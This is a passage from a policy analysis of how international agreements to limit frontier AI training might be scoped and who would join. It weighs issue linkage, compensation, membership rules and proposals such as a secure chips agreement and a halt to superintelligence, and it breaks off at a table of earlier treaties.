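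Countries with large markets can punish those with small ones at little economic cost to themselves. Conconi notes that the European Union can withdraw trade preferences from a developing country that violates international conventions on forced labour. The same threat against the United States or China would cost Europe much more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal to make trade penalties part of membership. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

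Weaker states have fewer options, but some could withdraw legal protections instead of withholding goods. Limão reports that Ecuador won permission to ignore its intellectual property obligations to the European Union, in retaliation for European trade policy on bananas. A follower might threaten to stop protecting the leader's AI companies from copying. However, *David's Sling*, an article on this kind of retaliation at the World Trade Organization, says that its potential as an effective remedy remains unclear.

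Governments can also use trade retaliation to enforce an AI treaty that doesn't mention it. If the threat were left unwritten, the treaty's scope would stay narrow even though trade was helping to enforce it, and the case would look like evidence against S3. Writing the threat down specifies which violations justify retaliation and how much, which reduces the risk that each side answers the other with harsher measures.

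The empirical support for S3 is thin. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, wrote that apart from some suggestive case studies and a few indirect statistical tests, there was no direct and systematic evidence that linkage keeps states committed to agreements. Linkage is hard to identify, and a threat that works leaves little trace because it prevents the violation.

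## What keeps the range of issues narrow

States have reasons to widen an agreement when their priorities differ, when someone needs compensation and when one issue can help enforce another. Koremenos and colleagues ask why, then, states don't link every issue to every other. They answer that each added issue also has drawbacks, and that rational states keep adding issues until the drawbacks of the next one would about equal its benefits.

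### What each added issue costs

Negotiations take longer when they cover more issues. Negotiators have to learn about each subject and what the other side wants from it, and then compare whole packages. If every issue has three possible settlements, three issues allow 27 packages and seven allow 2,187. Negotiators don't examine every package, but a government that accepts a stricter training limit in return for cheaper chips has to know how much it values each, and its ministries may disagree about that.

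An agreement that covers more issues also gives members more chances to demand extra benefits in return for their consent. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 units to the United States, China and their partners, and 3 of those come from a clause on chipmaking machines that needs Dutch consent. The clause costs the Netherlands 1 unit. The Dutch government would accept any payment above 1, but once the others have settled everything else, it can ask for almost 3. If the treaty could not work without the clause, the Dutch government could ask for almost 10.

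The third disadvantage is that failure on one issue can block agreement on all the others. If each issue has an independent 90 per cent chance of being settled, and the package requires settling all of them, a three-issue package succeeds 73 per cent of the time and a seven-issue package only 48 per cent. If each of the seven issues is worth 1 unit, the package yields 3.3 units on average, while seven separate negotiations would yield 6.3. Linking the issues is worthwhile only if it makes them much more valuable or much easier to settle.

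On the same assumptions, the more valuable an agreement is, the harder it is to justify adding to it. A new issue with a 90 per cent chance of settlement reduces the expected value of the existing package by a tenth, so it must be worth more than a ninth of that package. The new issue must be worth more than 1 unit if the package is worth 9, and more than 10 if the package is worth 90, perhaps because it prevents a catastrophe. An issue worth less may still belong in the agreement if some state would refuse to sign without it, as when the follower refused a training limit without access to compute.

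Assuming that negotiators settle each issue independently probably makes large packages look more fragile than they are. Two governments that trust each other enough to settle one issue are more likely to settle the next. Negotiators can also drop an issue that is going badly so that it doesn't prevent agreement on the rest.

### Taking issues off the table

According to Sebenius, removing an issue can create or destroy a zone of possible agreement, just as adding one can. In the earlier package of a training limit and shared access, the leader gained 4 units and the follower 3. Suppose the follower also insists on a rule about military AI that is worth 1 unit to it but lowers the leader's gain by 5. The leader would lose 1 unit by signing, so it refuses. Removing the military rule restores the deal. Removing shared access from the original package, however, would leave the leader with 1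 unit and the follower with −1, so the follower would refuse.

Trade negotiators have often left difficult subjects for later, so a narrow agreement can be the first stage of a broad one. Koremenos and colleagues note that the GATT omitted several important economic sectors, and that its successor, the World Trade Organization, later took in most trade issues, including agriculture and services. A 1965 agreement between the United States and Canada covered little besides trade in cars until the two countries made it part of the North American Free Trade Agreement.

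The American account of the Shenzhen understanding separates issues in this way. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Bessent said that the promise to keep humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition" and that the rivalry over AI would not affect it. He also said that the two presidents did not discuss the spying allegations surrounding Jensen Huang, the former head of Nvidia, when they met. The two countries might not have reached an understanding if it had depended on resolving either the rivalry or the allegations.

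Removing some issues would defeat the purpose of the agreement. Sebenius warns that unforeseen connections between issues can undermine attempts to remove one. If negotiators dropped chip tracking from a treaty on training limits because it was contentious, they would also lose their main way of checking compliance with the limits.

### Why these costs are high for frontier AI

AI may change considerably while governments negotiate. If they settled one issue at a time and each took two months, three issues would take six months and seven would take fourteen. At the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, the world's AI compute would grow by a factor of 1.8 in six months and 4 in fourteen. Fourteen months is also about twice as long as American models' lead over Chinese ones, so the capabilities each side was bargaining over could be out of date by the end.

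Separate teams could work on several issues at once, but someone would still have to negotiate trades between the issues. A shorter agreement with a review date might save more time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI restraint, suggests that repeated renewal could make agreement easier, because states that expect to deal with each other again have more reason to cooperate, though it does not model those renewals. Koremenos and colleagues cite formal work in which a series of short agreements preserves this incentive to cooperate and avoids the hard bargaining that a single long agreement provokes. They also warn that each renegotiation gives members another chance to hold up the deal.

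Secrecy makes military AI particularly hard to include. States are reluctant to disclose information that could make them vulnerable, and an inspector checking whether a human had approved a strike would learn how the army plans and commands its operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. They could leave these questions open because nothing else depended on the promise. If chip sales had depended on it, each government would have needed a way to tell whether the other had kept its word.

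Negotiators can leave military uses of AI out of a treaty that limits training, but exempting military training is harder, because a state could then evade the limit by training any model it liked in a defence ministry's data centre. Secrecy keeps some military subjects off the agenda, and it also makes a limit on training harder for states to accept, even when that limit is the treaty's only subject.

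Domestic ratification is another reason to keep the range of issues narrow. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 out of 100 can block it. Suppose 20 senators oppose a treaty that only limits training, and each added issue turns another 5 against it. The treaty could pass with two added issues, which would bring the opposition to 30, but not with three, which would bring it to 35. An issue that gained as many votes as it lost would not hurt the treaty's chances, and one that gained more than it lost could allow the treaty to pass.

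Including chips in an AI agreement would bring in an existing dispute between US officials. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has taken a harder line. Bessent has since played down the difference. A president who wanted a quick agreement on safety would have reason to leave chips out.

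Governments can also widen an agreement to satisfy opponents at home, for example by adding tariff relief for an industry that would otherwise object. Most researchers who study domestic opposition assume that each government deals with its own opponents. Sebenius (2012), in *Level II Negotiations*, asks how each side can help the other with its opponents. In an AI agreement, one government might help by withdrawing a demand that the other could never get ratified.

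Governments may find it easier to agree on prohibitions, which they can impose by law, than on promises of access to chips and models that companies own. After returning from Shenzhen, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to WGCU. If he carried this out, he could no longer offer such data centres to countries that want their own. Since compensating a country usually means promising to provide something, private ownership of chips and models tends to keep agreements narrow.

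Companies might not oppose a narrow limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured slower development. They were less sure that an international agreement was feasible.

### What the agreement is for, and how it ends

Two governments can agree to limit AI training for different reasons. One may fear that terrorists will use AI to design a pathogen, and the other that AI will put millions of people out of work. They could sign a treaty whose only rule is a limit on training compute, without agreeing on which fear justifies it.

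The disagreement would return when the two governments had to decide whether to raise the ceiling. Finke argues that a good condition for relaxing the limits must reflect whether the underlying risks have fallen, so the signatories must agree on the reasons for the limit as well as the limit itself. The risks he lists are AI systems acting on their own, military AI that undermines deterrence, engineered pandemics, and economic harms such as unemployment. In the example, the first government would want to raise the ceiling once defences against pathogens were good enough, and the second would want to wait for a plan for displaced workers. An agreement with narrow duties may therefore need a broad discussion before it can end.

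Finke reviewed eight treaty arrangements, from nuclear arms control to the Paris climate agreement. None of them specifies conditions under which the whole treaty ends because it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state can leave.

Finke would postpone the question. His proposed agreement among China and the members of NATO would limit compute immediately, for five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they agreed on cuts. Finke would impose the limit first because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

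Postponing the conditions keeps the first negotiation short, but it lets states hold up the agreement five years later. If the members cannot agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state that wants the limit to lapse could reject every proposal, and one that would accept an extension could demand concessions in return. Finke suggests that a subset of the signatories could have the power to approve the next phase, which would leave fewer states able to hold up the agreement.

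Exit rights also affect how much governments will put into one treaty. Finke expects governments to revise their views on AI faster than on other subjects, and to prefer agreements they can leave. He proposes letting a state withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about the time it has taken to build the fastest-constructed frontier data centre. If the same treaty covered tariff cuts and chip sales, exporters could lose both four months after a government changed its mind about AI. Separate agreements with separate exit terms would protect the trade, but trade could then no longer help to enforce the limit on AI.

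### When the leader has no reason to pay

Inequality can widen an agreement by giving states different things to trade, but it can also give the strongest state so good an alternative that it doesn't need to trade at all. The two-issue package shows where one effect gives way to the other. The limit is worth 6 units to the leader and costs the follower 2, while full access costs the leader 2 and is worth 5 to the follower. If the leader expects L and the follower F when talks fail, both will sign only if the share of access, s, satisfies

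(2 + F) / 5 < s < (6 − L) / 2.

| Situation | L | F | Least access the follower needs | Most access the leader will grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original package | 0 | 0 | 40% | 300% |
| Strong leader | 5 | 0 | 40% | 50% |
| Stronger leader | 5.5 | 0 | 40% | 25% |
| Stronger leader, endangered by the follower's AI | 2.5 | 0 | 40% | 175% |
| Danger shared by both | 2.5 | −3 | None | 175% |

As the leader's prospects outside the agreement improve, it offers less compensation. If it expects 5.5 units outside the agreement, it will grant only a quarter of the access, but the follower needs two-fifths, so the deal fails. A leader that expected more than 6 units would refuse the limit even if the follower asked for nothing.

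American officials sometimes speak as if the United States were in that position. The Straits Times reports that Bessent thinks the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead. Trump has warned that far-reaching international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. In the same week, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and said international frameworks were overdue. Canada has far less compute and can do less about the danger alone, so the contrast is consistent with the table, but it is weak evidence because either government may be posturing.

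Bessent's remarks also contain the main argument for a wider agreement. He said that people were already using Chinese models in cyberattacks. If a follower's AI can damage the leader's hospitals or power grid, the leader does worse without an agreement than its lead in compute suggests. In the fourth row of the table, the leader loses 3 units to this danger, a loss the limit would prevent. The leader is therefore willing to grant full access again, and the agreement widens.

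A leading state may doubt that it will win the race, or that winning will be safe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* finds that even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning may do better in a treaty, given plausible values for victory and for the risk of catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose an equal treaty is worth 1 unit, victory 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe 0. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 units if there is no risk of catastrophe, but less than the treaty if that risk exceeds one in six.

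The follower could also offer the leader concessions to join. If these made the treaty worth 1.1 units to the leader, a one-in-twelve chance of catastrophe would be enough for it to join. A follower might offer secure supplies of minerals or easier access to its market, and the agreement would then cover more issues because the weaker state was compensating the stronger.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. The model identifies outcomes that neither state would want to leave, but it does not predict what each state will expect the other to do. Two governments could therefore both prefer a joint pause and still race because neither trusted the other to stop.

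Even when the follower poses a danger, the leader may not pay it compensation. The leader might instead spend the money on better defences, or try to slow the follower by denying it chips, as the United States did with its November 2026 rule on rented compute. Compensation becomes attractive when these alternatives are expensive or ineffective, such as when the follower already has enough chips to build a dangerous system.

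If the follower fears the same disaster, the leader may get the limit without giving anything in return. In the last row of the table, failure would leave the follower 3 units worse off, so it accepts the limit without any access. It might still hold out for some access, since the leader could grant it and benefit from the agreement anyway, but an agreement on the limit alone is now possible. Whether danger widens or narrows an agreement therefore depends partly on which parties believe the danger is real.

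### Four predictions

The table below lists four predictions about scope, deduced from the drawbacks and benefits above. Koremenos and colleagues neither proposed nor tested them.

| Situation | Expected scope | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equals that share a danger | Few issues | They bring in trade or aid although both already want the limit |
| A leader that needs its followers' restraint | Many issues | The followers accept a bare limit that costs them more than it protects them |
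| A leader that does not need its followers | Few issues or no agreement | The leader pays for their consent anyway |
| A large and unequal group | Many subjects, with weak duties | Members accept costly duties across the whole agenda |

Two states that are nearly equal in their ability to cause the danger will choose few issues, even if they differ in wealth or total compute. Each can offer its own restraint in return for the other's, so adding an issue would put a valuable agreement at risk for a small gain. This prediction fails if the limit burdens one state much more than the other, because the more burdened state will want compensation.

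A leader that needs several followers accepts many issues in an agreement because the followers want different things. One may ask for chips, another for help with cyber defence and a third for lower tariffs. If they all wanted the same thing, one extra issue would be enough. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines this situation with one in which the leading states are near-equals. The United States and China would lead an agreement with one objective, to stop progress towards superintelligence, and its inducements are mainly for the other states whose cooperation they would need.

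A leader that does not need its followers may still sign a narrow agreement that requires little of it, such as a common format for reporting accidents. Testing this prediction would require judging how much the leader needs its followers before seeing the agreement. Otherwise, any narrow treaty could be taken as proof that the leader did not need them.

In a large and unequal group, each state wants its own concern on the agenda, and no state gains enough from the whole agreement to compensate all the others. Weak duties solve this problem because they make issues easy to add. A promise to "promote" access to AI takes little effort to keep and gives members little to block, and if a member neglects it, the other promises can survive. Under the marginal rule, the list of subjects can grow very long, while members that want binding limits on dangerous training must seek them in a smaller group.

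## Who is admitted, and how members change the agenda

States that form a smaller group to seek binding limits on AI training have to decide whom to leave out. The rational design conjectures conflict on how restrictive membership will be. M1 and M2 predict that states will restrict membership when cheating is tempting or when they are unsure what other governments want. M3 predicts that they will admit more states when they disagree about how to share the gains.

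### Keeping out likely cheats

The argument for M1 comes from the study of public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who don't contribute. If ten states pay for a research centre that publishes its results, each would prefer the other nine to pay. The stronger the temptation to let others pay, the more reason the willing states have to keep the results for members and turn away states that would not do their share.

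All three of the 2001 case studies that addressed M1 contradicted it, two of them with qualifications. Koremenos and colleagues had expected membership to work by excluding states that would not cooperate. They later pointed out that institutions rarely expel members, so exclusion punishes few cheats. The rarity of expulsions is weaker evidence than it looks, because expulsions would also be rare if the threat of expulsion deterred cheating, and because founders have no need to expel states they refused to admit.

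A more serious problem for M1 is that excluding a state can defeat the purpose of the agreement. In the Ruhr example, an agreement without Germany would do nothing for the Dutch. Likewise, with a limit on AI training, China would benefit from American restraint whether or not it joined, and if it were excluded, its developers could carry on as before.

Members can, however, withhold chips and restricted models from outsiders. M1 is therefore more plausible for an agreement that mainly offers chips than for one that mainly limits training. Withholding chips might also keep a country with no chip industry from building frontier AI, but it would only slow China, which makes some of its own chips and already has many more.

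### Entry conditions as a test of intentions

M2 concerns governments that cannot tell what a possible member wants. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of India's nuclear tests, which might have meant that India wanted to gain at Pakistan's expense or to protect itself against China.

Entry conditions can help members tell sincere states from insincere ones if sincere states find the conditions easier to meet. Suppose access to chips is worth 5 units to any state that joins, and the burden of opening data centres to inspectors is 2 units for a state with nothing to hide and 8 for one planning secret training. Only the honest state would apply. If the members offered more generous chip access, worth 9 units, both states would apply and the members would learn nothing from the applications.

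Larger inducements therefore attract more members but make the test less informative. This matters a lot if the condition is only a promise, but little if the inspections are thorough, because a state that really opens all its data centres has given up secret training, whatever it intended.

Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, found that NATO followed the logic of M2 when it admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, all former members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The candidates had to meet standards such as civilian control of the army, and states committed to cooperation were more willing to do so. But enlargement also damaged trust between NATO and Russia, which remained outside. An AI agreement among American allies could similarly damage trust between its members and China.

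Two of the 2001 studies supported M2 and none contradicted it. The test is of limited use for frontier AI, though, because a group can apply it only to states it could do without. The United States and China may doubt each other's motives, but neither can exclude the other from a treaty on frontier training without losing most of the benefit. Entry conditions are better suited to states that join after these two, and they also can't reduce uncertainty about the technology itself.

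### Why a dispute over gains can open the door

M3 rests partly on the idea that extra members provide more ways to balance gains and losses. Suppose a leader gains 6 units from a limit on training and a follower loses 2, but the leader considers everything it could offer the follower too dangerous to share. A third state might solve the problem by opening its market to the follower's exports, so that it loses 1 unit and the follower gains 3. In return, the leader helps the third state with cyber defence, so that the leader loses 1 unit and the third state gains 4. Overall, the leader gains 5 units, the follower 1 and the third state 3, although the leader and the follower could not have reached a deal alone.

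Three case studies supported M3, but James Morrow's study of prisoner-of-war treaties did so for a different reason. As Koremenos and colleagues summarize it, states mainly disagreed about which rules and standards to adopt. Wide membership helped because each state that joined signalled that it accepted the same ones, without any state having to trade anything. A common rule on human control of military AI might spread in this way.

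The two explanations imply different scopes. The agenda grows if states admit more members in order to trade with them, but it can stay limited to a single standard if they admit members to establish that standard. Koremenos and colleagues treat Morrow's explanation as exploratory because anyone can rescue a theory by changing its reasoning to fit each case. They would want to see the same explanation fit several cases.

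### The smallest group that would be enough

Each extra member makes negotiations harder, so governments might look for the smallest group of states whose restraint would be enough, either to make restraint worthwhile for the members or to remove the danger. These two goals can require different groups.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt would gain about six months if the United States acted alone, and a couple of years if China joined. Suppose each year of delay is worth 4 units to a state that halts, and the state gives up 5 units by halting. The United States would get only 2 units from halting alone, so it would not halt. If China halted too, each country would get 8 units and give up 5. The two countries are then the smallest group that gains from restraint, even though the danger returns when a third developer catches up.

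To remove the danger, the group also has to stop developers elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think a coalition starting with the United States and China would "likely be sufficient" because of the two countries' influence on others. Their argument depends on the pair's power to recruit or suppress other developers.

In a companion piece, MIRI also counts Taiwan and the Netherlands among the key states because they control essential steps in making chips. Belfield would start with five chip-producing countries: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He notes that many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, whereas each of the sensitive goods overseen by the main nuclear export-control group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

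The entries in this table are judgements.

| Group | What it could stop | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Training by American companies | Chinese developers, who would soon catch up |
| United States and China | Nearly all frontier training today | New developers that can buy or rent chips elsewhere |
| Five chip-producing countries | Most new supplies of advanced chips to outsiders | Chinese training on chips that China already has or makes |
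| China and the five chip-producing countries | Frontier training today and most new chip supplies | Training on chips already in other countries, or with much cheaper methods |

The last group comes closest to removing the danger, but perhaps not all six states would have to sign. Washington might use its export rules to secure Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation without giving either government a seat. Those governments would then bear part of the cost of a treaty they had no say in, and might enforce it less carefully.

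The smallest sufficient group may also grow over time. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a dangerous system needed a cluster of 100,000 H100s today, about 3,700 would be enough after three years, and about 400 after five. One MIRI post suggests that the computation needed to match existing models might fall by as much as a factor of 60 each year, in which case fewer than 30 H100s would be enough after two years. Many more countries could then host a project to build such a system.

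MIRI expects chip controls to shrink the useful stock of chips outside the coalition as existing chips wear out and become obsolete. But if AI methods improved by a factor of 60 a year, those gains would outpace any plausible rate of wear, and restraint by chip producers would soon have little effect. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware, which widens the agreement to cover universities.

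### New members bring their issues with them

A state may agree to join only if the agreement deals with something it cares about, so negotiators in effect choose members and issues together. The earlier calculation for adding issues therefore also applies to admitting members. If a state brings an issue with a 90 per cent chance of settlement, admitting it is worthwhile only if it adds more than a ninth to the agreement's existing value.

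Taiwan shows how including an important member can add a difficult issue to the negotiations. China claims Taiwan as part of its territory and would object to a treaty that treated it as a sovereign state. Both belong to the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined as a "separate customs territory". An AI agreement could use a similar formula, or it could avoid the issue by placing obligations on chip companies through other members' export rules. Either option would take time to negotiate, even though the dispute is unrelated to AI safety.

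The number of relationships among members also grows quickly. A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two members have 1 relationship to manage, ten have 45, and twenty-nine, the number that signed the WAICO agreement, have 406. Most of these pairs will never have a dispute about AI, and a central body can save members much of the work by collecting one report from each. Both of the 2001 case studies that examined this found that states centralize more when there are more of them.

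Even with centralization, false alarms become more likely as membership grows. If inspectors wrongly suspect a given member in 2 per cent of years, a treaty with two members will have at least one false alarm in about 4 per cent of years. With ten members the figure is 18 per cent, and with twenty-nine it is 44 per cent. A treaty that large would not last long if any suspected violation suspended everyone's duties, so large groups need a procedure for investigating before anyone retaliates.

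### Does a wider membership make an agreement shallower?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a group can reach a deeper agreement if it starts with the states keenest to cooperate and admits the others gradually. If every state joined at the start, the reluctant ones would hold down the level of cooperation.

For example, suppose three states would accept at most 10, 8 and 2 inspections a year, the same number must apply to every member, and each member can veto it. The first two states alone can agree on 8 each, or 16 in total. If the third joins, all three can agree on only 2 each, or 6 in total.

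Michael Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that this result depends on all members having to adopt the same policy. If the three states could accept different numbers, admitting the reluctant state would do no harm, because the first two could keep 8 each and the third could add its 2, for a total of 18.

Gilligan's reply is convincing for subjects where contributions add up. A government that tests half of its companies' models makes everyone else somewhat safer, even if another government tests all of its own. The reply is less convincing for a prohibition on dangerous training, where the weakest duty matters more than the total. A developer could move a prohibited project to the member that accepts only two inspections, and the other members' stricter rules would not protect them.

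An agreement could therefore have a strict common rule on dangerous training and flexible duties on everything else. The trade-off that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described would still apply to the common rule. Members could ease that trade-off by compensating the third state enough for it to accept 8 inspections, but that would probably mean adding another issue.

### Four designs

The following proposals differ mainly in which states they treat as indispensable.

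| Design | Who joins | What members get | Issues that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | The United States and its chip-producing allies, then importers that meet safety standards | The right to import advanced chips in large quantities | Chip tracking, domestic AI regulation and inspections |
| Halt to superintelligence | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | Supervised computing, technical help and protection from a shared danger | Training limits, research bans, chip supplies, sanctions and possible use of force |
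| Partnership of middle powers | States with AI talent and data centres but no frontier models of their own | Guaranteed, cheap access to models they build together | Cost sharing, computing, intellectual property and security |
| Universal agreement through the United Nations | All 193 member states | A vote, and probably some promise of help | Development, human rights, military AI and anything else members raise |

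Belfield models the **Secure Chips Agreement** on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A new International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether countries met them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to countries that failed to meet them, but a country could regain access by complying. Belfield thinks access in return for compliance would remain attractive because states cannot usefully stockpile chips, which go out of date within a few years or even months.

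Belfield discusses three objections to his proposal. Excluded states would have more reason to smuggle chips, develop their own or find methods that need fewer. Importers such as the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that allows some countries a technology and denies it to others. China might also see the agreement as hostile. Belfield answers that American controls already cut China off, and that his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access.

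In 2024, Belfield described chip smuggling as relatively small and insignificant, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. The United States might have trouble meeting the standard itself. Belfield expected his proposed agreement to build on rules that made American companies report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked the executive order behind those rules in January 2025.

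The strongest objection is that China would probably stay out, which would repeat the Ruhr problem. Belfield expects an agency made up of American allies because of the general rivalry between the US and China, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. Such an agreement could spread good practice among allies and Gulf importers, but it would leave China, the second-largest developer, free to train any model it liked on the chips it had.

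**The halt to superintelligence.** The MIRI draft is mainly concerned with that developer. The United States and China would lead, and MIRI proposes offering other states access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, with technical assistance and shared costs for poorer countries. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services, and under Article I of the draft only members could own or operate chips that, unsupervised, might lead to superintelligence. Members could respond to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks.

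MIRI accepts critics' objection that cautious states might stop while reckless ones carried on outside the agreement. Researchers could move abroad, non-members could sell cheaper AI services because they had no safety rules to follow, and monitoring every non-member would be expensive. MIRI replies that non-members could do little without chips, and the coalition would control almost all of them. It cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how to treat a state that pursues a dangerous technology. But North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and MIRI says that a single superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. The plan can therefore work only if non-members have very few chips.

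A harder objection is that the two indispensable members do not want the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that rivals unite against a serious enough threat, as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union did against Nazi Germany and as Chinese Nationalists and Communists did against Japan. It describes a scenario in which one of the two governments becomes fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to pause.

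These examples show that such coalitions are possible, but they include only coalitions that formed. Britain and France negotiated with the Soviet Union in the summer of 1939 without reaching an agreement, and the wartime alliance began only after Germany invaded Soviet territory. MIRI concedes that the threat from AI is less clear and less external than an enemy army, and a government that waits for evidence as clear as an invasion might get it too late.

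**The partnership of middle powers.** In a plan published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership that leaves out both leading countries. Its members would be "bridge powers", which have substantial AI skills and resources but cannot keep up with the frontier alone, and they would share the fixed cost of training. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster behind it will cost about $20.6 billion, though they warn that the figures are unreliable.

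The partnership is also meant to attract researchers. By the paper's count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That is a generous estimate of how many the partnership could recruit, since it includes people who left those countries long ago and have well-paid jobs in California.

This partnership would build AI rather than restrain it, so outsiders who refuse to join are less of a threat to it. Its main weakness is that it would depend on American-designed chips. Each of the planned European "gigafactories" (large AI data centres) would need over 100,000 advanced chips, which the United States could withhold. According to the proposal, ending this dependence would require a separate investment in chipmaking. Members could use access to Dutch lithography machines as leverage, but doing so in a dispute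 would put the whole project at risk.

The partnership could also make a later treaty on restraint harder to reach. If it succeeded, there would be a third frontier developer, and the United States and China could no longer limit frontier training on their own. But its members would then have something to give up, which would strengthen their claim to a seat and to compensation. Abecassis and colleagues want them to become "rule-makers" in AI governance instead of accepting what others decide.

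**A universal agreement.** The United Nations already includes nearly every state and covers a very broad range of issues. The appeal of a universal agreement follows from M3, especially in Morrow's version, because a rule that almost every government has publicly accepted is hard to dismiss as one bloc's preference. States without compute would also have a vote on a technology that could harm them.

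An agreement open to every UN member would admit states regardless of their intentions, and terms that 193 governments can accept are unlikely to be demanding. It would also be difficult to enforce, because only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every member, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The agreement could therefore constrain these two leading states only as far as they allowed, even though every other state would be involved in negotiating it.

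### Starting small and expanding

A group can start small and admit others later, but it has to decide who joins first. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would begin with the states most willing to cooperate. For frontier AI, these may be states with little development to restrain. Canada's prime minister has called for international rules, but a strict limit on training in Canada and similar countries would leave nearly all frontier development unaffected. The group could instead start with the most important states, the United States and China, but their governments are much less willing to cooperate.

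MIRI tries to get around this by starting with small commitments between the important states. In its suggested sequence, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin to track AI hardware at home. They then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. Next, they jointly test ways of checking compliance and negotiate limits on training. Other countries join once those limits are in a treaty.

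The early steps would do little to make AI safer, but they would help with the uncertainty that M2 describes. A government that failed to announce a large training run would reveal something about its intentions before its rival had given up anything valuable. But small steps take time, and Scher and colleagues warn that the spread of chips and better methods makes a halt harder to verify every year, so governments that took the danger seriously might want to skip some steps.

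The order of entry also affects who pays. Suppose it costs 30 units a year to monitor the countries outside an agreement, the members split this cost equally, and membership is otherwise worth 5 units a year to a small state. The state would lose by joining as the third member, when its share would be 10 units, but gain by joining as the seventh, when its share would be about 4.3. If every small state reasons this way, none joins early. MIRI proposes that the large founders pay most of the cost at the start. Two founders could do so if the agreement were worth more than 15 units a year to each of them.

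Countries that join late carry less of the burden but have to accept rules that others wrote. This helps the founders keep the agreement demanding, since a newcomer cannot insist on renegotiating the training limit before it joins. It can also discourage countries from joining. India might refuse a treaty drafted by the United States and China, even if it would have signed the same terms had it helped write them.

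### Separate classes of member

Founders can admit a state with fewer rights or duties instead of keeping it out. All European Union members discussed a common currency, for example, but only some met the requirements and chose to adopt it. The International Monetary Fund gives larger members more votes. Koremenos and colleagues expect control to become more unequal as members' contributions become more unequal, but only one of their case studies addressed this, and it gave qualified support.

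The MIRI draft has two classes of member. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, decides unanimously, and the other members follow its decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement can adapt faster if few states have to approve a change. If each council member independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting an amendment, a council of two would pass it 81 per cent of the time, a council of five 59 per cent and a council of ten 35 per cent.

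The other members would take on heavy obligations under this arrangement. The draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university, so many countries with no frontier AI would have duties under it. A technical body could later tighten the thresholds, and only the council could stop it. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, help dismantle its own ability to build superintelligence. If states are as risk-averse as the rational design theory assumes, many would want a say in the thresholds before they signed. The draft gives every member representatives in the division that decides which research to restrict, but the council can veto the division's decisions.

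Abecassis and colleagues propose a milder division between founding members and research partners. Partners could join some of the work while the founders kept control of the most sensitive parts. Each country's access to the models could depend on how much money, computing, data or staff it contributed. This division would make scope depend less on membership, because a state could join for one subject without adding its other concerns to everyone's agenda.

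Membership classes cause less resentment if states can move between them, but the rule for promotion has to suit the purpose of the agreement. Giving a council seat to every state above a compute threshold would reward governments for building what the treaty is meant to limit. The founders could instead give seats to states that supply essential equipment or host many of the inspections, which would favour the Netherlands and Malaysia over a country that had just bought many chips.

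## What earlier treaties show, and where the theory is weak

Governments have often paired an unwelcome duty with something that reluctant states wanted. The four treaties below help us judge the theory because the states involved were very unequal and argued about who would gain. Membership figures are recent, and some are rounded.

| Treaty | Agreed | Members | Main subject | What negotiators joined to it |
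|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | About 190 | Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons | Peaceful nuclear technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament |
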